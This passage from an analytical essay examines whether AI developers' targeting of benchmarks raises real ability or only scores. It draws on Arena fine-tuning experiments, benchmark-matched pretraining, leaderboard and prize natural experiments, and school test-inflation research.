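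LMArena's view is that any larger gain has to come from a better model, but the Llama 4 case complicates this. In April 2025, Meta's "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena then said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons.

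AI News reports that the version the public could download ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena scored it. The drop suggests that targeting had raised the experimental version's score a lot, but outsiders don't know everything that differed between the two versions. Voters preferred the experimental version's answers, so it was better by the Arena's measure, but its ranking was a poor guide to the model people could use.

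### Training on Arena data

Testing on the Arena also gives a company the questions that users ask, many of which recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. They tested how much such data helps with a *fine-tuning* experiment, in which an existing model is trained further on a smaller dataset.

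The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest covered instruction following, mathematics, code and other languages. Each copy trained for 1,300 steps on 128 examples at a time, or about 166,000 examples. The researchers compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

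| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

This dose-response experiment compared training with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. Going from 0% to 30% raised the win rate by 19 points, while going from 30% to 70% raised it by only 7. With 500 prompts, the margin of error on each gain is about 6 points, so the benefit of 70% over 30% is uncertain. The total gain is 112% of the starting win rate, a figure that the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* repeats.

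LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a gain of 112% on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate 98.6% with the Arena's. That correlation is for models in general, though, and could be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that such data helps on Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't measure how many points the data would add to a model's Arena score.

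The MMLU scores show no gain and no steady decline. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefits of Arena data don't generalise, but MMLU is a weak test of that. It measures knowledge through multiple-choice questions, and a model could become much better at answering people's requests without learning more chemistry. Prompts from users of a different chat service would have been a better test of whether ability improved. The researchers also trained only one model for each amount of Arena data, so some of the differences in MMLU scores may be variation between training runs.

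### Giving every model the same practice

Another approach is to give all models the same preparation and see which differences remain. As described earlier, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned models from roughly 2022 to 2024 on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K almost disappeared. Models pretrained with more computing power still scored higher afterwards, so the fine-tuning had not simply brought every model to the same maximum score.

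That comparison doesn't show whether practice caused the original gap, since newer models differed from older ones in many ways. The researchers therefore tried to recreate the gap using only models from before November 2023. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on the same data for one pass. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original lead of about 7 and 19 points. When the researchers trained both groups further on the same data, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

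Task practice was therefore enough to produce a lead as large as the one newer models had. This doesn't prove that practice caused their lead, but together with the disappearing gap it makes other explanations less likely. The researchers also measured progress by the best scores that models reached with a given amount of computing. By that measure, the improvement since November 2023 was about a sixth as large after all the models had practised as it was before.

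In the standard format of MMLU, the model sees a question with four options and picks a letter. The researchers also tested a format in which the model sees only the question, and they checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability as a continuation. In this format, the newer models led older models trained with the same computing power by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests but had apparently learned little more than the older ones.

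These results come from models that predate systems such as OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) applied the same idea to training for mathematical reasoning. Its method needs only one practice problem with a known answer, which the model trains on first. The model then attempts each of the benchmark's own questions many times, and the training rewards the answer it gives most often, without using the answer key.

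Models that developers had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B originally scored about 27 points higher on average than the base model, but the gap almost vanished after every model went through this preparation. To check that the models weren't just fitting the specific questions, Wang and Heckel prepared them on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. The scores were nearly the same.

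One family of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. Its developers had trained it on the written reasoning of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that it learned something that practice alone could not provide. A lead that survives equal practice is better evidence of an ability effect than one that disappears, which probably came from familiarity with the task. Familiarity can still be valuable to users if the model would otherwise fail at a task it could quickly learn.

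### Matching pretraining data to a benchmark

Fine-tuning happens late in a model's development. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, tested targeting at an earlier stage, the choice of web pages for pretraining. Developers already filter these pages and often adjust their filters according to benchmark results. The Apple researchers made the targeting explicit with a method they call benchmark-targeted ranking:

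1. Convert about 10 million web documents, and example questions from the chosen benchmarks, into lists of numbers that represent their content, so that similar texts have similar numbers.
2. For each example question, rank the documents from most to least similar.
3. Score each document by the best rank that any question gave it. A page that closely matches one chemistry question therefore beats a page that loosely matches hundreds of questions.
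4. Train a small, fast program to recognise documents with scores in the top tenth, and use it to sort the whole collection of billions of documents.
5. Keep the best-scoring tenth of the text and train the model on it.

The researchers chose documents using questions from the benchmarks' training sets. In one of their two document collections, they also removed text that overlapped with the test questions. Choosing documents using the test questions instead made almost no difference (62.4% against 62.3%), so leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the results.

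The researchers trained more than 500 models of different sizes. When they targeted ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, models needed less computing power to reach a given average score on those benchmarks. Models trained with the best existing filters needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much, and models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much. The figure for unfiltered text varied by benchmark, from 1.8 times for WinoGrande, a test of language understanding, to 10.4 times for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

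Targeting one benchmark at a time produced models that did well mainly on that benchmark. The table shows scores on three of the ten benchmarks, with the targeted benchmark in the first column. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions.

| Target | MMLU | TriviaQA | WinoGrande | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
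| WinoGrande | 27.7 | 21.7 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| All ten | 48.9 | 40.4 | 71.0 | 62.3 |

The model that targeted WinoGrande scored 27.7% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. The model that targeted TriviaQA scored higher, because TriviaQA and MMLU both test knowledge. The effect of targeting one benchmark on scores elsewhere therefore depends a lot on which other benchmark a researcher checks.

The researchers also tested larger training runs on 39 other benchmarks. The model targeted at the ten standard benchmarks scored 1.7 points higher on them than the model trained with the existing filter (66.5% vs. 64.8%), but 2.1 points lower on the other 39 (44.2% vs. 46.3%).

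That loss may overstate the harm, because the existing filter was probably not neutral. Its makers had tested candidate filters against benchmarks, and the 39 benchmarks come from their own test suite. When the Apple researchers targeted these 39 directly, the model scored 46.4%, only 0.1 points higher than with the existing filter, possibly because that filter already suited these benchmarks well. If so, the comparison is partly between models aimed at different benchmarks.

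The number of targeted benchmarks also mattered. The model that targeted the 39 benchmarks scored 65.0% on the ten it had not targeted, slightly above the score with the existing filter. In smaller runs, going from one targeted benchmark to five didn't improve scores on untargeted ones, but targeting more than five did. An industry that targets dozens of varied benchmarks may therefore improve general ability more than one that targets three or four. The study covered only English text and did not test whether the differences persist after fine-tuning.

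### When gains carry over to other tasks

Several experiments from 2026 tested transfer more directly. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the Olmo 3 model on one half, or on reworded problems with the same solutions. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When only four in 10,000 training items were such rewordings, scores on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

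Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve. The benchmark related to MuSR was a set of detective puzzles. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, barely above the 24% expected from guessing, so a modest gain in reasoning might not have shown up in the score. The result for the unseen half is more useful because it supports the earlier point about Kaggle that a gain on held-back questions can't establish an ability effect.

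Coding provides a closer test of transfer. Almost half the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from one project, Django, a tool for building websites. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) wrote three other kinds of task from Django's code: writing a missing function, completing a half-written one and repairing a broken one. They tested public models that other teams had fine-tuned on recordings of bug fixing in order to raise SWE-bench scores. These models improved little or not at all on the new tasks or on LiveCodeBench. Fine-tuning on one of the three Django tasks didn't help with the other two either.

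The models' skills did not carry over to the new tasks, even though the code and programming language were the same. But the models had learned to fix bugs with tools and over many steps, while the new tasks required a single answer without tools, so they could not use part of what they had learned. The research team also points out that leading developers report gains across many benchmarks, which is stronger evidence of general improvement than a gain on SWE-bench alone.

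Transfer can also happen between tasks that look unrelated. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports that training a model on office tasks raised its score on SWE-bench Pro. Long tasks in both fields may require similar habits, such as checking results before continuing. However, the experiment used only one training run of one model, and did not compare office training with an equal amount of software training.

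All of these experiments varied the training data, but a manager usually controls effort. *PostTrainBench* (2026) set effort more directly by instructing AI agents to train a small model for "maximum performance" on a named benchmark. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) did something similar with eight benchmarks that involve images, sound or video. Six agents worked on each benchmark, and in 25 of the 48 combinations of agent and benchmark, the model's average score fell below its starting level. The best agent raised scores by only 0.73 points on average, and longer runs that used more tokens did not reliably produce better models. Intense targeting can therefore have no effect on scores, at least when whoever is doing it isn't very skilled. A study that measures effort will find a smaller effect than one that measures how much suitable training data a model received.

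### How the three main experiments compare

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Effect on the targeted test | Effect on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Share of Arena data in fine-tuning: 0%, 30% or 70% | Win rate on ArenaHard up by 26 points at the highest dose | MMLU down by 0.6 points at the highest dose and 2.1 at the middle one |
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Practice on similar tasks: none, or one pass through the data | Up by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K | Not tested for the fine-tuned copies alone |
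| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | Pretraining text: an existing filter, or text similar to ten benchmarks | Up by 1.7 points on the ten; 1.8 to 2.8 times less computing for the same score | Down by 2.1 points on 39 others |

The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because the experiments started from different amounts of targeting. Singh and colleagues began with no Arena data, and many of the older models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used had seen few multiple-choice questions. The Apple researchers compared their method with a filter that others had already improved using benchmarks, so they measured the effect of additional targeting. Compared with unfiltered text, their method gained 3.2 points on the ten benchmarks. Today's leading developers already target well-known benchmarks, so the effect of one more engineer or dataset is probably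 closer to the smaller figures.

All three experiments found that targeting a benchmark had a clear effect on scores. The evidence on whether it also affected ability is less consistent, partly because the researchers used such different tests of ability.

### From one model to the whole industry

The concern about publishing benchmarks is justified only if publication makes developers do more targeting than they otherwise would, and that targeting makes models more capable. These experiments test only the second condition. If a published benchmark didn't change what developers worked on, it would have no effect, however well targeting works.

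*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that the first step happens routinely. It says that researchers introduce a benchmark on which models do badly, developers respond by building similar training data and practice environments, and scores then rise quickly. The market for training environments fits this description, but the paper doesn't compare what developers built with what they would have built without the benchmark.

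The experiments may also miss some of the largest benefits of targeting. In each one, the researchers applied a known training method to a model for a limited time. Over several years, engineers trying to beat a benchmark may invent a new method, as AlexNet's designers did while working on contests such as ImageNet. That method may then improve models at many other tasks. An experiment with a fixed method can't measure this benefit, or the harm done when researchers across the industry neglect a promising idea because it doesn't raise widely watched scores.

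Finally, a higher score at the end of an experiment does not show that scores will grow faster from then on. Suppose the computing power that a developer uses for training doubles every year. Better training data that halves the computing power needed for any given score would bring every later score forward by one year, but after that jump, scores would grow at the same rate as before. For benchmarks to speed up growth, developers would have to keep finding new savings that they would not have found without a benchmark.

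## Changes in attention that progress did not cause

Experiments on single models can't show how the whole industry responds when a benchmark becomes more prominent. Researchers can't assign benchmarks to companies, but outside events sometimes change how strongly developers target a benchmark. If such an event affects progress only through targeting, economists call it an *instrumental variable*, or instrument. Researchers can use it to remove the bias from reverse causality and common causes.

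Ideally, a lottery would decide which benchmarks get more attention. Suppose the organiser of a popular index has 40 suitable benchmarks but room for only 20, and chooses them at random. Over the next year, developers spend an average of 10 engineer-months on each included benchmark and 6 on each excluded one. Scores rise by an average of 14 points on the included benchmarks and 12 on the others. Inclusion therefore brought 4 more engineer-months and 2 more points, for an estimated effect of half a point per engineer-month. Developers may still prefer benchmarks on which they expect to improve, but random selection spreads those benchmarks evenly between the two groups, apart from chance differences.

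The two-equation model gives the same answer. If winning adds c to v, the part of attention that progress doesn't explain, then attention rises by c/(1 − bg) and progress by bc/(1 − bg). Dividing the rise in progress by the rise in attention gives b, the true effect of targeting, whatever the value of g.

Real organisers don't choose benchmarks by lot. If the organiser in this example had picked benchmarks whose scores would have risen 2 points more anyway, the gap would be 4 points and the estimate would double. The error is larger when entry changes targeting only a little. If entry brought one extra engineer-month, the same 2 points would add 2 points per engineer-month to the estimate, four times the true effect.

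Outsiders would also have to use a proxy for engineer-months, such as launch mentions. Index entry can increase launch mentions without any extra work on the benchmark, because companies may copy the index's results into their announcements. It is safer to report how much entry itself raised scores than to divide that increase by the change in the proxy.

### Entry into a widely watched index

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. VentureBeat reports that developers and business customers follow its rankings closely. In version 4.0, from January 2026, the company dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which AI companies had long cited in their marketing.

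Such changes have exact dates, but Artificial Analysis seems to choose benchmarks partly by how much their scores can still change. On June 16, 2026, it replaced Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench Telecom, a customer service test, with newer versions that "better separate frontier models" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Benchmarks that separate frontier models usually leave them room to improve, so scores would probably rise faster even without targeting.

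GDP.pdf, a benchmark from Surge AI, illustrates this problem. Models answer professional questions about 100 documents and get credit for a task only if they meet every criterion that experts set for it. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a best score of 33.2%, by GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark has 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task if each document has one task. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 34% of the tasks, and at 95% it would pass about 51%. A small general improvement could therefore add 17 points without any targeting. GDP.pdf is one of the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's index, and a study that counted it as a treated benchmark would attribute those points to its addition to the index.

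Removal from an index has the opposite problem. Organisers often drop a benchmark because models have nearly solved it, so progress caused the removal.

τ²-Bench allows a closer comparison, because the index included its telecom tasks but left out its airline and retail tasks. All three sets of tasks have the same makers and a similar format, so a researcher could check whether telecom scores rose faster than airline and retail scores while telecom was in the index. But if Artificial Analysis chose telecom because models had the most room to improve on it, this comparison would have the same bias.

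Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models that anyone can download, had more than 2 million visitors in ten months, according to InfoQ (2024). In June 2024 the company replaced all of the leaderboard's benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives some reasons that have little to do with expected progress, such as errors in MMLU and a scoring rule in GSM8K that penalised wordy models. It also reports that GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had ended up in fine-tuning data. But the company also wanted scores that would start rising again, as the title suggests. *Challenging Human-Level Models* likewise links the change to models approaching human-level results on the old tests.

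An earlier change to the leaderboard was closer to an accident. In November 2023 Hugging Face added GSM8K, WinoGrande and DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic. Within weeks it removed DROP because the scoring software mishandled correct answers, for example by cutting numbers off at the decimal point, and not because of progress on the benchmark. After repairing the scoring, a researcher could compare later gains on DROP with gains on the two benchmarks that stayed. But the fault may have put developers off DROP, and this is only one case.

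### A design for the 2024 leaderboard change

The replacement in June 2024 offers more cases. Hugging Face added six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR, IFEval (following instructions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and the hardest problems from MATH. The controls would be benchmarks that the company seriously considered but rejected, preferably for reasons such as cost or licensing. A researcher would need the company's shortlist to identify them.

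The leaderboard ranked only open models, so developers of closed models had less reason to respond to it. Closed models can therefore show how much faster scores on the chosen benchmarks would have risen anyway. The researcher would run open and closed models from the six months before the change, and from six to twelve months after it, on all the benchmarks under the same conditions. The results might look like this:

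| | Gain by open models | Gain by closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Six benchmarks that entered | 18 points | 12 points |
| Twelve rejected candidates | 10 points | 8 points |

Open models gained 8 points more on the benchmarks that entered than on those that did not. Closed models also did better on the benchmarks that entered, by 4 points, probably because Hugging Face had chosen benchmarks with room for improvement. The estimated effect of entry is therefore (18 − 10) − (12 − 8) = 4 points.

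This subtraction is correct only if open and closed models would otherwise have benefited equally from the choice of benchmarks. It would understate the effect if closed-model developers also responded, or if they were already targeting GPQA for other reasons. Measuring the effect on ability would also require new tasks that test the same skills.

Eighteen benchmarks are also too few. If the difference between open and closed models' gains has a standard deviation of 8 points across benchmarks, the smallest effect the study could usually detect is about 2.8 × 8 × √(1/6 + 1/12) = 11 points. Detecting a 4-point effect would take about 47 new entries and 94 rejected candidates. Artificial Analysis's changes in 2026 might add around ten entries, but the company created some of those benchmarks itself, so they may have no earlier scores or rejected candidates to compare with.

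Organisers could remove the selection problem by choosing at random among benchmarks they consider equally suitable. They would still need to make many such choices and keep each chosen benchmark in the index long enough for developers to respond.

### Prize money

Prizes are another possible instrument. François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, and in June 2024 he and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, which offered contestants more than $1 million. The best score on the hidden test rose about 13 points in about four years, from about 20% in a 2020 contest to 33% just before the launch. It then rose more than 22 points in about six months, reaching 55.5% by the end of the 2024 contest.

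The prize may explain that timing, but the founders chose ARC-AGI because progress on it had been slow while models were improving elsewhere. Language models also became more capable during those years, and some entrants used them, so scores might have jumped in 2024 without a prize. A fair comparison would need other benchmarks where progress had stalled and someone considered offering a prize but didn't.

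The contest is also weak evidence about the largest companies, because entries had to run offline with limited computing power, which ruled out the leading closed models. Kaggle has run many contests with different prizes, and comparing them would avoid relying on a single case. But sponsors may offer more for problems they consider important or hard, and a problem's importance or difficulty could affect progress directly.

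### How easy a benchmark is to run

Developers will probably use a benchmark more if they can run it with one command. Hugging Face's software package lighteval comes with many popular benchmarks already set up. Chu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with working code got more citations, which suggests that convenience matters, at least to academics. It is less clear whether convenience affects how strongly leading developers target a benchmark, since they can afford engineers to set up any benchmark they care about.

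Maintainers of such packages add benchmarks that people want, so a benchmark's popularity can make it more convenient to use. Convenience also varies with the kind of test. Multiple-choice questions are cheap to run and grade automatically, which also makes it easier to train models on similar questions. Scores could therefore rise faster on convenient benchmarks even if developers gave them no extra attention.

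Accidental delays in adding benchmarks to the package would be better. Suppose users request 50 benchmarks, and volunteers add some within a week and others after six months because the one person who understands the code is away. If the delays are unrelated to the benchmarks' difficulty or popularity, the researcher could compare progress on the two groups during those six months. The package's public history would show the dates, but someone would have to read the discussions to learn why each delay happened.

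### What happened in schools

Education researchers have studied targeting in schools for decades, because governments have long judged schools by test scores. In *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, Jennings and Bearak (2014) made something close to a dose-response comparison, using results on individual questions from three states' mathematics and English tests. (NCLB is No Child Left Behind, the 2002 law that required American states to test pupils every year and penalised schools whose results were too low.) The dose was the share of earlier tests that covered a particular standard, meaning a skill in the state's curriculum, and the outcome was how well pupils did on later questions about that standard.

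Pupils did better on standards that had made up more of the earlier tests, and Jennings and Bearak infer that teachers had concentrated on the skills they expected to see. The later results could not have affected what the earlier tests covered. But test writers may have favoured basic skills that teachers would have stressed anyway, which could also explain the better results. The study also doesn't show whether pupils could use those skills outside the state test.

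A study of Kentucky addressed that question. In 1992 the state introduced KIRIS, a test that included written and practical tasks, and rewarded or penalised schools largely according to how much their scores changed. Pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with little consequence for schools. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, compared gains on the two tests.

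Fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, while NAEP scores fell slightly. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the state gains were therefore "bogus". Mathematics scores rose on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but roughly four times as much on KIRIS. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found that teachers credited the first gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

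"Bogus" may be slightly too harsh even for reading. NAEP reading scores fell nationally over the same two years, so Kentucky's pupils may have learned a little more than they otherwise would have. Kentucky's NAEP reading score then rose between 1994 and 1998. Some people questioned this gain because the state had excluded some pupils with disabilities from the 1998 test, but *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a second analysis confirmed it. The ability effect may have taken longer to appear than the score effect, or other parts of Kentucky's school reform may have produced the later gain.

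Kentucky's early results were also extreme. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) made a much larger comparison, using about 630 two-year changes in state scores between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. Gains on state tests exceeded gains on NAEP by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years, about a fifteenth of the gap in Kentucky reading. States that gained more on their own tests also tended to gain more on NAEP, with a correlation between about 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the years and on how much error the researchers assumed in the state scores. A test that schools target can therefore exaggerate progress and still help show where progress was greatest.

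Some dispute that a gap between two tests is a sign of inflated scores. In the 1990s, minority pupils in Texas made large gains on the state's test but much smaller ones on NAEP, a national test. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* examined whether such gains were valid. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that scores should rise more on a test that matches the state's curriculum than on a general one. This is a reasonable explanation for part of the gap. Koretz answers in Education Week (2008) that scores on a well-matched test still become inflated if schools neglect other material that the scores are supposed to represent.

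In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps blames inflated scores on lax test security, whether or not the tests have consequences for schools. Leaked questions could raise scores without much learning, as contamination does for AI models. But leaks don't easily explain why pupils did better on the standards that earlier tests had covered most, unless the leaked questions covered those standards too.

### Applying the school studies to AI developers

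The school studies are most useful for explaining how targeting can raise a score without an equal gain in ability. Koretz argues that teachers can inflate scores only if they can predict something about the coming test, such as its content or format. AI developers can often download the exact questions, so they could inflate a benchmark's score even more easily. KIRIS's practical tasks did not prevent score inflation, so making AI benchmarks more realistic may not be enough either.

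The comparison is less useful for estimating the size of the effect. States required schools to give a particular test, while AI developers choose their own targets, so expected progress probably has more influence on targeting in AI. Pupils' average scores also change slowly from year to year, which made Kentucky's jump stand out, but models improve so quickly that a similar jump might be ordinary progress. AI also has no real equivalent of NAEP, which would have to be a test that stays comparable for years and that developers have little reason to target.

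Jennings and Bearak's method could still help with the shortage of cases, because it compares skills within a test rather than whole tests. MMLU covers 57 subjects, with 1,534 questions on professional law and only 100 on abstract algebra. If every question counts equally, a 10-point gain in law raises the overall score about 15 times as much as a 10-point gain in algebra. A researcher could write new questions for each subject and check whether models improved most in the subjects with the most MMLU questions.

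MMLU took its questions from freely available sources, so forecasts of AI progress probably had little influence on each subject's share of the questions. However, a subject with many practice exams online may also have plenty of other text that helps models learn it. Testing older models on MMLU would show whether models were already improving faster on the subjects with more questions before it came out in 2020.
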